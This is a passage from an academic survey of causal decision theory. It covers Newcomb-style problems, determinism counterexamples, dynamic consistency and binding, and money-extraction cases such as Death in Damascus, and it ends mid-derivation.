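Nothing Suzie does can affect the world of 10 million BC, so on Lewis's account P would have the same truth value whichever way she moved her hand. Let p be her probability for P. The causal expected utility of raising her hand is 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1, and that of lowering it is p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10. Raising is therefore better by $9, whatever p is. So CDT recommends raising her hand, even though Suzie knows that if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1.

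The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and a committed two-boxer might give the same answer to both. Ahmed replies that many thoughtful people take both boxes even when the predictor is perfect, but that everyone he tried the new case on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred to lower their hand. The causal decision theorists among them insisted that CDT did not really advise otherwise. He adds that only a "space cadet" would believe in an infallible predictor, while many sensible people believe in determinism.

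A causal decision theorist could say that if determinism is true, Suzie has no free choice, so no theory needs to advise her. *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample*, Ahmed's 2013 paper, treats this as the theory's only defence and counts it as a reason to reject the theory. His earlier paper also has a version without determinism. In it, Q is a proposition about the distant past, and the laws make Q 80 per cent likely to be true if she lowers her hand and 80 per cent likely to be false if she raises it. Raising wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise. Lowering wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. Raising is $2 better whether or not Q is true, yet people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average and people who lower them gain 20 cents. The reply that she has no free choice doesn't work against this version, but the case is much closer to an ordinary Newcomb problem, where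 two-boxers already know the objection that their choice does worse on average.

### Elga's pair of bets

Schwarz (2014) explains in *Decision-making under determinism* that the trouble arises because Suzie controls neither the past nor the laws, but under determinism the two together entail what she does. Nobody can hold both fixed and still vary the choice. As McNamara (2024) describes in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, if the choice had been different, either something would have violated the laws or the distant past would have been different.

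Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, turns this into a dilemma with two bets, both adapted from Ahmed. Let D be the proposition that a particular set of deterministic laws holds without exception, and suppose the agent thinks D is more likely than not.

In "Betting on the laws", an agent endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. She cares only about being right. It seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

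"Newcomb on the past" defines H as the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that an agent now raises her hand. She gets a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T if she keeps her hand down. She cannot affect H, and keeping her hand down gets her T more than raising it, whether or not H is true. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has a similar reason to keep her hand down here.

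Some figures show how the two obvious ways of supposing a different act perform. Suppose that her probability for D is 0.9, that she thinks she is as likely to raise her hand as not whether or not D is true, and that if D is false H has a probability of one half. A correct answer about the laws is worth $1, M is $1,000,000 and T is $1,000. The expected payoffs are then:

| What gives way | Laws: raise | Laws: keep down | Past: raise | Past: keep down |
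|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laws | $0.45 | $0.55 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| The past | $0.90 | $0.10 | $950,000 | $51,000 |

The first row follows Lewis. If D is true and she is not going to raise her hand, raising it would take a miracle, which would make D false and her endorsement wrong. Raising it therefore wins only if D is true and she was already going to raise it, and the probability of that is 0.45. Keeping it down wins if D is already false, or if D is true but keeping it down would take a miracle. She therefore keeps her hand down, betting against laws that she is 90 per cent sure of.

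The second row keeps the laws and changes the past, which means giving up two-boxing. It gives the obvious answer in the bet about the laws, but in the other bet raising her hand comes out $899,000 ahead.

Elga proves that no alternative will do better. His proof covers every theory that values an act by its expected payoff under the probabilities the agent reaches by supposing that she performs it. EDT is one such theory, and so are the standard versions of CDT. Call the probabilities after each supposition a to f:

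| Supposition | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because H and D together entail that she raises her hand, while D without H entails that she doesn't.

The theory can favour endorsing D in the first bet only if it makes raising her hand more likely to win than keeping it down. Raising wins with probability a and keeping it down wins with probability d + f, so a must be greater than d + f, and therefore greater than d. In the second bet, the theory must favour keeping her hand down however small T is compared with M. It can do so only if raising her hand doesn't make H more probable, so a + b must be no greater than d. Then a must also be no greater than d, which contradicts the requirement from the first bet.

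A second result of Elga's bears more directly on independence. Suppose the agent tries to give H the same probability under both suppositions, and likewise D, reasoning that she can affect neither. Then a + b = d and a = e. The second row adds up to 1, so 2a + b + f = 1, and a, which is now her probability for D, cannot exceed one half. So anyone who thinks D more likely than not cannot treat both the past and the laws as independent of her act. Here, unlike in the standard Newcomb problem, the charge of inconsistency succeeds. It applies to the general rule that one should hold fixed the probability of everything outside one's influence, but not to someone who holds fixed only the predictor's forecast.

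### Ways out of the dilemma

Elga, who describes himself as a causal decision theorist, thinks each assumption can viably be rejected and doesn't choose between them. One could say that people do influence which laws hold under determinism, or give up two-boxing only in the odd case where the prizes depend on what the past determines. One could also let the kind of supposition vary with the decision, holding the laws fixed in the first bet and the past fixed in the second. This last option gives the intuitive answer to both bets, but Elga points out that nobody has a general rule for when to switch, and it isn't obvious how to treat a bet that combines the two.

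Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* proposes adding impossible worlds to Lewis's account. In these worlds the agent acts differently even though the past and the laws are unchanged and together rule out the act. This holds fixed everything she cannot affect, but it requires reasoning about worlds that contain a contradiction.

James Joyce, a defender of CDT, proposed in 2016 that if D is true the agent faces no real decision, because one of her apparent options is impossible. She should therefore consider only what would happen if D were false. Kment tests this with another bet in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, even someone almost certain of determinism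 should bet on indeterminism, risking $1,000,000 to win $1.

### Fusco's changing credences

Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's algebra but rejects the assumption that the agent evaluates both bets with the same probabilities. According to Fusco, the prizes on offer can change how likely the agent thinks she is to perform each act, which in turn changes her probabilities for what the predictor predicted or what the laws determine. Even if she starts with the same probabilities in both bets, they may differ by the time she acts.

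Fusco's example uses an excellent predictor that leaves money in one of two New Jersey towns. The agent lives in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. If the predictor expected her to stay, it left $10 in Hoboken, and if it expected her to leave, it left $15 in Secaucus. She starts with a probability of 0.75 that she will stay, and the same probability that the predictor expected her to. Under CDT, staying is then worth $7.50 and leaving is worth $3.75. As she inclines towards staying, she becomes surer that the money is in Hoboken, until she is certain that she will stay and that the money is there.

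In a second problem, the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever it expected. Going to Secaucus is always $5 better, so she goes, and on the way she becomes sure that her account did not receive the $20. From the same starting point, the two problems lead her to opposite acts and opposite final beliefs. Fusco thinks the same can happen with Elga's bets. The agent can become confident that D predicted she would raise her hand with the first bet, and that D predicted she would keep it down with the second.

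An obvious objection is that she might face both bets at once, with a single set of beliefs. Fusco answers that the combined bet is a new problem with its own payoffs. In the New Jersey case, staying would then pay $30 if the predictor expected it and nothing otherwise, while leaving would pay $25 or $20. Neither act dominates, so a two-boxer isn't already committed to either.

This blocks the step from Elga's proof to a refutation of CDT, because his two inequalities now concern different sets of probabilities. But it doesn't provide a way of supposing acts that gives both verdicts. If the laws would have been different, the agent in the example above does 10 cents better by denying D, however likely she thinks she is to raise her hand. If the past would have been different, she does $899,000 better by raising it in the second bet, whatever she expects to do. Changing her mind about her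 own act also doesn't make D less likely than not, so Elga's second result still prevents her from holding both H and D fixed. Fusco declines to say whether the laws or the past would have been different, and suggests that the practical question doesn't depend on the answer. This is true in New Jersey, but the answer does seem to affect what the agent should do in Elga's bets.

### Kment's mixture of the two theories

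Kment does not require two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. He starts from the principle that a deliberating agent should never consider worlds that contradict what she is certain she cannot causally affect. Lewis's miracles violate this principle because they require a determinist to consider worlds where the actual laws fail. Kment therefore evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the unaffected facts, including the past and the laws.

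The result is a weighted average of EDT and CDT. Let Det be the hypothesis that the unaffected facts determine whether the agent performs act A, and let w be her probability for Det on the assumption that A is compatible with those facts. Then

U(A) = w × (EDT's value for A, given Det) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value for A, given not-Det)

Suzie is certain of determinism, so w is 1 and EDT's advice applies. Lowering her hand is worth $1 and raising it is worth −$1. In Elga's first bet, suppose that neither act is determined if D is false. With the earlier figures, the probability that raising her hand is compatible with the unaffected facts is 0.55 (0.45 where D determines it, and 0.10 where D is false). Endorsing D is therefore worth 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 82 cents, and denying it is worth about 18 cents. In the second bet, Kment's formula favours raising her hand, so it does not preserve Elga's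 two-boxing verdict.

Kment's theory can also recommend betting against a law that the agent believes in. Kment imagines someone who is 60 per cent confident that a law L holds and determines that she will deny L, 10 per cent confident that L holds and determines that she will assert it, and 30 per cent confident that L is false and neither act is determined. She is therefore 70 per cent confident in L. But assuming that she can assert L rules out the first possibility, so the probability of L falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or one quarter. Assuming that she can deny L rules out the second, so the probability that L is false is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third. The theory therefore tells her to deny L. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it makes the theory somewhat less appealing, since its first success was to let people bet on the laws they believe in.

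In Newcomb's problem, someone certain that the past and the laws determine her choice should take one box, even if the predictor sometimes errs, while someone certain that they don't should take both. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, the first person values one box $979,000 above two, as EDT does, and the second values two boxes $1,000 above one, as CDT does. Critics object to the jump between these verdicts. An agent who believes that the past gives her eventual choice a chance of 0.9999 should still take both boxes, but she should take only one if she comes to believe that the past settles her choice completely. Kment replies that the advice jumps because her beliefs do. While both acts are possible, she learns nothing about what is in the opaque box by assuming that one of them is possible. Once she is certain that only one is possible, assuming that it is one-boxing implies that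 she will take one box, and so that the million is probably there.

For anyone between these extremes, the stakes heavily favour one-boxing. If w is the same for both acts, taking one box is better when w × $979,000 is greater than (1 − w) × $1,000, that is, when w is above about 0.001. So on Kment's theory, a two-boxer facing these prizes has to be more than 99.8 per cent sure that the past and the laws leave her choice open.

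## Verdicts that change between planning and acting

Several of Gardner's correspondents would have tried to settle on one box before the prediction and taken both boxes after it. A causal decision theorist does the same on principle. Critics object to this change of verdict, even if neither verdict involves a contradiction.

A plan specifies what to do at each choice point in a sequence. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* (2021), calls a plan *choosable* if an agent who was sure to follow it could rationally settle on it in advance. A plan is *implementable* if, at each choice point, she could rationally do what it specifies. *Dynamic consistency* is the condition that the choosable plans are exactly the implementable ones. Nobody expects this of an agent whose wishes change, such as someone who plans to eat half a cookie but finishes it once it is in front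 of her. The dispute is about agents who want the same things throughout, update their beliefs in the standard way, and know that they will choose rationally at every step.

An agent who cannot trust her later self to follow a plan may want to *bind* herself, or commit irrevocably in advance. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two ways to understand this. The agent could have an extra option that takes her straight to the outcome of a plan, with no further decisions on the way, or she could have extra willpower, so that she always does what she planned. Only the extra option helps a strict follower of CDT, because using willpower to take a step that CDT forbids would mean abandoning the theory. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, compares the bound agent to an automaton, since she takes one box when the time comes but no longer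 decides to.

### What a commitment is worth

Suppose the chooser learns about the game before the predictor examines her, and the predictor is correct for 99 per cent of one-boxers and 99 per cent of two-boxers. If she binds herself to taking one box, the predictor will probably notice and put the million in the opaque box, so her expected payoff is $990,000. If she doesn't, she knows she will take both boxes. The predictor will probably foresee this, so her expected payoff is only $11,000. EDT gives the same two figures in the standard problem. CDT gives them here because binding herself before the examination would help cause the prediction.

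Once the predictor has made its forecast, a commitment can no longer influence it. Under causal decision theory, taking both boxes is again worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever probability the agent assigns to the million being there.

| Time of decision | One box | Both boxes | What CDT would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the examination | $990,000 | $11,000 | Up to $979,000 to be bound to one box |
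| After the forecast | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Up to $1,000 to be released |

Someone who follows causal decision theory would pay a large sum to commit to taking one box and later pay again to be released from that commitment, even though they value money just as much as before and have learned nothing about what is in the box. Someone who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) would not pay for the release, but they would show a similar reversal if they could see the contents of both boxes.

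The option to buy a release benefits the chooser only if it comes as a surprise. Suppose everyone knows from the start that a bound chooser can buy her release for $400 after the forecast. She will buy it, since it brings her $1,000. The predictor will probably foresee this and leave the opaque box empty. Her expected payoff is therefore $11,000 minus the $400 fee, or $10,600, which is $400 less than if she had never bound herself. Before the examination, she would pay up to $979,400 to remove this option. An ordinary resolution to take one box has the same defect, because she can abandon it for free.

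In a review of Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Weirich (2015) reports that causal decision theorists think it can be rational to make oneself a one-boxer before the prediction, but still hold that taking only one box is an irrational choice.

The forum post *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* argues that time consistency is the only puzzling thing about Newcomb's problem. According to the post, the question has no answer until someone specifies when the chooser is deciding. The post compares the problem to one in monetary policy that the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed in 1977. A central bank does best if it expands the money supply when the public doesn't expect it to, because employment rises. The next best outcome is not to expand when the public expects no expansion. Expanding when the public expects it is worse,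 because it only causes inflation, and failing to expand when the public expects it is worst, because it causes a recession. If expanding corresponds to taking both boxes, and the public's expectation to the forecast, these outcomes rank in the same order as the payoffs in Newcomb's problem. The bank would like to commit itself not to expand, but once the public has formed its expectations, the bank does better by expanding.

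The parallel explains why a causal decision theorist changes her verdict, but it doesn't settle the dispute with one-boxers. In the standard problem she chooses after the forecast, and one-boxers think she should take one box even then.

### Satan's Apple

A well-known defence of agents who would benefit from binding themselves uses a puzzle without a predictor. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden.

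In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Satan offers the pieces faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece's utility equals its fraction of the apple, and expulsion lowers Eve's utility by 10 units. Eve believes that accepting one piece has no bearing on whether she will accept the others. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will be expelled even if she refuses the first. If she is going to take only finitely many others, accepting the first won't get her expelled. Either way, accepting it gains her half a unit, so she accepts. The same reasoning applies to every later piece. She eats the whole apple and gains 1 unit, but loses 10 by being expelled, so she ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece.

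If Eve had to choose all her pieces at once, she could avoid this. Any finite selection is better than the whole apple, though none is best, because she could always add one more piece. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this with choosing an outfit. If someone has finitely many outfits to choose from, and her green pants go better than any others with whatever else she wears, the best outfit must include them. With infinitely many outfits there may be no best one, so it doesn't follow that she should make the better choice in every category.

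The problem is harder when Eve chooses piece by piece. If she can bind herself, she can commit to taking only the first million pieces. If she can't, planning to stop there doesn't help, because she will do better by taking the next piece when Satan offers it. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she is sure her present choice won't influence her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece, which gets her expelled.

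They try to make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with an infinite series of advisers. Each sits in a separate cubicle, decides about one piece, and cares only about Eve's welfare. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and each of the others should recommend taking theirs. None of them makes a mistake, but their combined advice ruins her. If adviser 37 thought that the others reasoned as he did, he could have a reason under EDT to refuse, since his refusal would be evidence that they were refusing too. As causal decision theorists, Arntzenius and colleagues reject that reason.

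They conclude that an agent like Eve can be perfectly rational and still come to ruin, only because she cannot bind herself. In their view, decision theory evaluates individual decisions, and there are no further norms for whole sequences. A person only ever faces one decision at a time, so if each of her choices is rational, they think she cannot be criticised. They do criticise people who fail to use a power they have. Suppose Fred will win a prize if he says "1" infinitely often, and forming an intention to do so at the start would make this more likely. If he could form that intention and doesn't bother, they consider him irrational.

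A causal decision theorist can defend her reversal in Newcomb's problem in the same way. Like Eve, she lacks a useful power, and that isn't a fault in her reasoning. Satan's Apple also shows that foreseeable ruin doesn't depend on CDT's treatment of predictions. Meacham notes that EDT also leads Eve to ruin if she regards her choices as evidentially as well as causally independent. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* adds that people in such cases can be exploited endlessly even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

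### Meacham's objections to the defence

The general claim behind this defence, which Meacham calls the *Binding Principle*, is that a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

Meacham's main objection is that an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, because she has more options. If a theory leads someone without those options to disaster, its success in other circumstances is no defence. He compares a man trying to avoid Death, when Death has already predicted which city the man will go to. If the man had a coin whose fall Death couldn't predict, he could use it to choose a city and survive half the time. But that wouldn't justify a theory's advice to someone who has no such coin.

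Meacham accepts the weaker principle that it is unfair to blame any one theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But some rules do avoid disaster in Satan's Apple. Under one such rule, agents do whatever they would originally have wanted to bind themselves to do. Eve could follow this rule and stop after finitely many pieces without any special power.

The defenders can reply that this rule has Eve refuse a piece of apple when taking it would do her no harm. They and Meacham agree about what happens to her and what each rule recommends, but disagree about whether the disaster at the end counts against a theory when every step it recommends is right by its own standard.

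Another of Meacham's cases shows a limit to how much the Binding Principle could help CDT. Suppose the predictor decides whether to fill the opaque box before the chooser is born. She can never influence the prediction, so CDT never recommends that she bind herself to taking one box. Someone would have to pay her at least $1,000 to accept such a commitment. She takes both boxes and probably finds nothing in the opaque one. Her verdict never changes, yet she does as badly as any other two-boxer. So the inability to bind oneself can't fully explain why two-boxers end up poorer.

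The principle would also deprive causal decision theorists of one reply to the complaint that they end up poorer. The reply is that EDT loses money in other cases, such as one Arntzenius published in 2008. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. CDT recommends betting on the Yankees whatever the predictor says, which wins $7 on average over the series. EDT always recommends the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them wins more than one on the Yankees and a losing bet loses less. A bettor who follows EDT therefore loses $7 on average.

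An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing any predictions, so the Binding Principle would excuse her losses here. It wouldn't excuse the losses of a causal decision theorist whose predictor acted before her birth. Meacham, who rejects the principle, thinks both theories' losses count against them. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) gives another case, involving choices over time, in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

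### Newcomb Insurance

The chooser can influence the forecast before it is made but not afterward, which can explain why her verdict changes between the two times. Ahmed's 2014 book describes a case, Newcomb Insurance, in which she can never influence the forecast, because it is complete before she makes the first of her two choices.

She first faces a Newcomb problem with smaller prizes. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. Then, before she sees what is in the opaque box, she must bet on whether the forecast was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 if it was and loses $75 if it wasn't. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 if it was and loses $25 if it wasn't. Her total payoffs are these:

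| Plan | One-boxing forecast | Two-boxing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Each plan that includes betting "right" is dominated by the plan of making the other box choice and betting "wrong", which always pays $50 more. So CDT seems to rule out betting "right" if she chooses a whole plan at once.

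Now suppose she makes the choices one at a time and works backwards from the second. If the predictor's accuracy is R, betting "right" has an expected payoff of 25R − 75(1 − R), or 100R − 75, which is positive when R is above 0.75. At 99 per cent accuracy she expects to gain $24 by betting "right" and to lose $24 by betting "wrong", so she will bet "right" no matter how many boxes she took.

She takes this into account at the first choice. Let q be her probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing. Taking one box is then worth 125q − 75(1 − q), or 200q − 75, dollars, and taking both is worth $25. One box is therefore better if q is above one half and worse if it is below. Either way, CDT leads her to carry out one of the dominated plans.

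Its advice about the bet therefore seems to depend on whether she treats her two acts as one decision or two, even when she learns nothing between them and wants as much money as possible throughout.

Two-boxers commonly argue that a one-boxer always knows she could have done better by taking both boxes. Ahmed devised the case to show that they can't use this kind of criticism against EDT. He argues that anyone who condemns an act for this reason should also condemn a sequence of acts for it, and CDT then fails the test too. EDT also fails it. With 99 per cent accuracy, EDT values the four plans, in the order of the table, at $123, $75, $25 and −$23. It recommends taking one box and betting "right", whether the agent chooses a whole plan or one act at a time. So EDT is dynamically consistent here, but it recommends a dominated plan.

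In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed traces the trouble to the causal decision theorist's using the same evidence in two different ways. When she chooses how many boxes to take, she doesn't count the link between her act and the prediction in favour of either option. Once she has acted, she relies on that link to decide how to bet.

### Control over one choice at a time

Schwarz replies that the comparison between whole plans is irrelevant to someone who controls only her present choice. Suppose she is confident that the predictor forecast one-boxing, and she is about to take one box and then bet "right", which would get her $125. She would get $25 if she changed only the number of boxes, and $75 if she changed only the bet. The plan that pays $175 differs in both acts, and she can't choose both at either stage. So each act is the best she can do when she performs it.

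She might wish she had taken both boxes, so that she could now bet "wrong" and make $175. Schwarz thinks she has nothing to regret, because if she had taken both boxes, she would have come to believe that the predictor had foreseen it, and would still have bet "right".

Weirich makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect control. People directly control the options in the decision they now face, but they control a sequence of acts only through the acts in it. So one should judge a single act by comparing it with its alternatives, but judge a sequence by asking whether each act in it was rational. A causal decision theorist can then reject dominated acts without rejecting every dominated sequence.

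Schwarz compares the agent's future acts with another person's. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both prisoners would do better if both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone. Schwarz recognises that the comparison is imperfect because the prisoners want different things, whereas the agent and her later self want the same thing. One might expect two people who want the same thing to carry out the better plan.

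They can't do so here because they would disagree about the forecast. When the chooser favors the $175 plan, she is confident that the predictor forecast one-boxing. If she started the plan by taking both boxes, she would soon believe that the predictor had forecast two-boxing, and betting "wrong" would look like a mistake. A note reminding her of the plan wouldn't help, since she would still remember it. Her beliefs about the forecast stay the same only if she does what she expected to do.

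### Remaining undecided

CDT favours betting "wrong" in a choice between whole plans, but the agent can't settle on either plan that includes that bet. If she leans towards taking two boxes and betting "wrong", she becomes more confident that the predictor forecast two-boxing, and taking one box with the same bet then looks better. If she leans towards taking one box with that bet, taking two looks better again. Schwarz holds that the only rational attitude in such a situation is to remain undecided, and that some process other than rational choice will eventually produce an act.

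The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. Suppose it can foresee that she will be undecided but not what she will finally choose. In the choice between plans, she should then be evenly undecided between one box and two, while intending to bet "wrong". All four cells in those two rows are equally likely, so she expects $75. If she faces the choices separately, three attitudes to the first are stable. She can settle on one box and expect $125, she can settle on two boxes and expect $25, or she can stay undecided, expect $75 and then bet "wrong".

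Remaining undecided would match the solution to the choice between plans. But Schwarz favours a version of CDT that selects the best of the stable attitudes, so he recommends taking one box and then betting on "right".

If the predictor can also foresee how her indecision will end, then in choosing between plans she should instead be evenly undecided between the two dominated ones, both of which include betting "right". She again expects $75, the average of $125 and $25. So the apparent conflict over the bet disappears, but under Schwarz's preferred theory she should still settle on one box if she chooses one act at a time.

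She can't rationally choose a definite plan in either version, so neither version contains a plan that she could choose but not carry out. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* adds a coin to produce such a plan. She may now let a fair toss decide how many boxes she takes, and the predictor can foresee that she will toss the coin but not how it will land. Tossing and betting "wrong" pays $125 on average if the predictor forecast one-boxing and $25 if it forecast two-boxing. The two forecasts are equally likely when she tosses, so this plan is worth $75. It is the only plan she can rationally choose. If she makes the choices separately, however, she can settle on one box, bet "right" and expect $125.

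So being able to bind herself to a plan would cost her $50. If the contents of the box were fixed, the coin plan would do at least as well as the other plan. Both would pay $125 if the box is full, and if it is empty, the coin plan would pay $25 while the other would lose $75. But someone who can choose a whole plan can't settle on one box, and a predictor that foresees this is less likely to leave her the $100. This is an exception to the claim by Arntzenius and colleagues that rational people should welcome the ability to bind themselves.

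Schwarz also considers a more permissive version of CDT, which lets her choose any act that looks best assuming she will choose it. This version allows her to carry out the coin plan one step at a time, but it also allows her to take one box and bet "right", which she couldn't rationally choose as a plan. So it removes only half of the inconsistency.

### Whether anyone could face Newcomb Insurance

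Neal argues that ordinary means could not give a predictor the accuracy that Newcomb Insurance requires. An ordinary Newcomb predictor can exploit statistical patterns in who takes one box and who takes two. Such patterns are much harder to exploit if some sensible participants use CDT to choose a whole plan, since they will keep changing their minds.

Neal imagines a display that reads "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. The number showing when a hidden timer runs out is the participant's final choice. Each time she leans towards one number, she finds a reason to switch to the other, so she keeps pressing the button until time runs out. Her final choice is in effect random, although she never decided to choose at random.

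Betting "wrong" with one box is worth $75, and with two boxes it is worth 200p − 25, where p is her probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing. She is indifferent between them when p is one half, and her vacillation keeps p near that value. Suppose that the moment when she stops is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If she takes one box with probability r, the predictor is right with probability

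½ × r + ½ × (1 − r) = ½

The second stage requires an accuracy above 0.75, or she would have no reason to bet "right".

Putting some money in the transparent box doesn't solve the problem. With $40 in it, she is indifferent when p is 0.3, and the predictor can then be right at most 70 per cent of the time. Its accuracy could reach 75 per cent only if the transparent box held $50 or more. But then taking two boxes and betting "right" would pay at least as much as taking one box and betting "wrong", so one of the two dominance relations would no longer hold.

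To do better, the predictor would have to foresee the timing of her button presses, which might depend on a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. Neal thinks only a detailed simulation of her thoughts could do this. He argues that, with such a simulation, CDT would lead her to take one box and bet "right" whether she chose a plan or decided one act at a time, so the inconsistency would disappear.

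This is a good argument against a predictor that is accurate about every sensible participant, but a weaker one against a predictor that deals only with people who make their choices one at a time. Such a person can settle on one box, expect to bet "right", and become more confident in her choice as she thinks. Neal accepts that this method seems to give a stable decision, though he doubts that a careful thinker would let her first guess about the forecast determine the result. If many people do reason this way, a predictor could learn to recognise those who start out expecting a one-boxing forecast. So the dominated pair of acts could occur in practice, even if nobody could build a reliable predictor of people who choose whole plans.

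### When the inconsistency has a cost

Unchanged desires don't by themselves make it irrational to commit to one-boxing before the prediction and then want to be released from that commitment afterwards. The early commitment can cause the million dollars to be in the box, but the later choice can't. A one-boxer may still reject the later verdict that she should take both boxes, but she needs an argument that doesn't rely on the verdict having changed.

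In Newcomb Insurance, the inconsistency doesn't leave a follower of Schwarz's version of CDT worse off. With 99 per cent accuracy, she expects $123 from taking one box and betting on "right". If she could choose whole plans, she would remain undecided and expect only about $75. It would be odd to call her irrational for not doing what she would have done if she could choose whole plans, since that ability would lower her expected winnings.

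A case that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow put to Schwarz is more troubling. There are three boxes, A, B and C. The chooser picks one and may then keep it or pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A follows C). A reliable predictor has predicted which box she will end up with and left that box empty. It put $100 in the next box and an invoice for $100 in the one after that.

Suppose she picks A. Let x be her probability that the predictor expected her to keep it, and 1 − x her probability that it expected her to exchange A for B. Keeping A is worth 100x − 100, because A contains the bill if the predictor expected her to end up with B. Exchanging it is worth 100x − 60, because B contains the $100 if the predictor expected her to keep A. The exchange is better by $40 whatever x is, so according to CDT she should pay. The same is true if she picks B or C. She ends up with an empty box and loses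 $60, but she would have lost nothing if she had been someone who keeps her first box. Every plan to exchange is also dominated, because she could have picked the second box at the start and saved the $60.

Schwarz replies that she should keep it if she remains undecided at the first stage and the predictor can't foresee which box she will pick. All three forecasts are then equally likely, so she gains nothing from the exchange. If the predictor can foresee her pick, Schwarz agrees that she has to exchange, and he calls the case "still worrying".

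CDT can explain her decision to pay, because when she makes it, paying leaves her $40 better off than refusing would. She hasn't contradicted herself, and the decision doesn't result from a later change in her desires. But she can foresee from the start that she will waste $60, and she could prevent this if she were able to bind herself. Meacham's objection is strongest here, because she could refuse the exchange even without that ability, and following a rule that required her to refuse would leave her richer. The predictable waste is therefore a drawback of CDT, even if every step is rational by CDT's own standard.

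Other decision theories may also be dynamically inconsistent. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) examines charges of dynamic inconsistency against both EDT and CDT. It argues that, under the assumptions about belief that support those charges, any decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates will have a similar problem.

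## Whether causal decision theorists can be made to lose money

In Gallow's three-box case, a causal decision theorist loses $60 that she could have kept. Other critics have devised simpler offers, in which she pays a seller although she could walk away for free. These offers rely on *decision instability*, where settling on any available act gives the agent reason to prefer another.

### Death in Damascus

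Gibbard and Harper (1978) retell an old story, "Death in Damascus", in which a man meets Death in that city. Death looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man rides to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

Now suppose the man knows how Death works. Death filled in an appointment book weeks ago. The book names the city where Death will be, and it is almost never wrong. The man will die if he is in that city and live if he is in the other one.

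Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, gives survival a utility of 100 and death a utility of 0. Let d be the man's probability that the book lists Damascus. Under CDT, staying is worth 100 × (1 − d) and fleeing is worth 100 × d. If d is 0.3, staying is worth 70 and fleeing 30, so he should stay. But once he decides to stay, he has to expect the book to list Damascus. If d rises to 0.99, staying is worth 1 and fleeing 99. Deciding to flee would reverse the figures again.

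By Meacham's definition, a decision is unstable if, whichever act we assume the agent performs, some other act has a higher expected utility on that assumption. Newcomb's problem is stable for CDT because two-boxing has the higher expected utility whichever act we assume. Armendt (2019) points out in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that Brian Skyrms's 1982 "mean demon" example has the same form as Death in Damascus.

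EDT is indifferent between the two cities, because the man has the same tiny chance of surviving in each. He will probably die whichever theory he follows, so the story doesn't show that CDT does worse than EDT. A critic has to add a safe option to show that.

### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) adds a case in which a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy. Both think his prediction has a 75 per cent chance of being right. The buyer cares only about her average winnings, and she can't make a random choice that the seller couldn't foresee.

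| Seller's prediction | Her probability for it | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys neither | p₀ | $3 | $3 |
| She buys box 1 | p₁ | Empty | $3 |
| She buys box 2 | p₂ | $3 | Empty |

The probability that box 1 contains money is p₀ + p₂, and for box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. Since the three predictions have a total probability of 1,

(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

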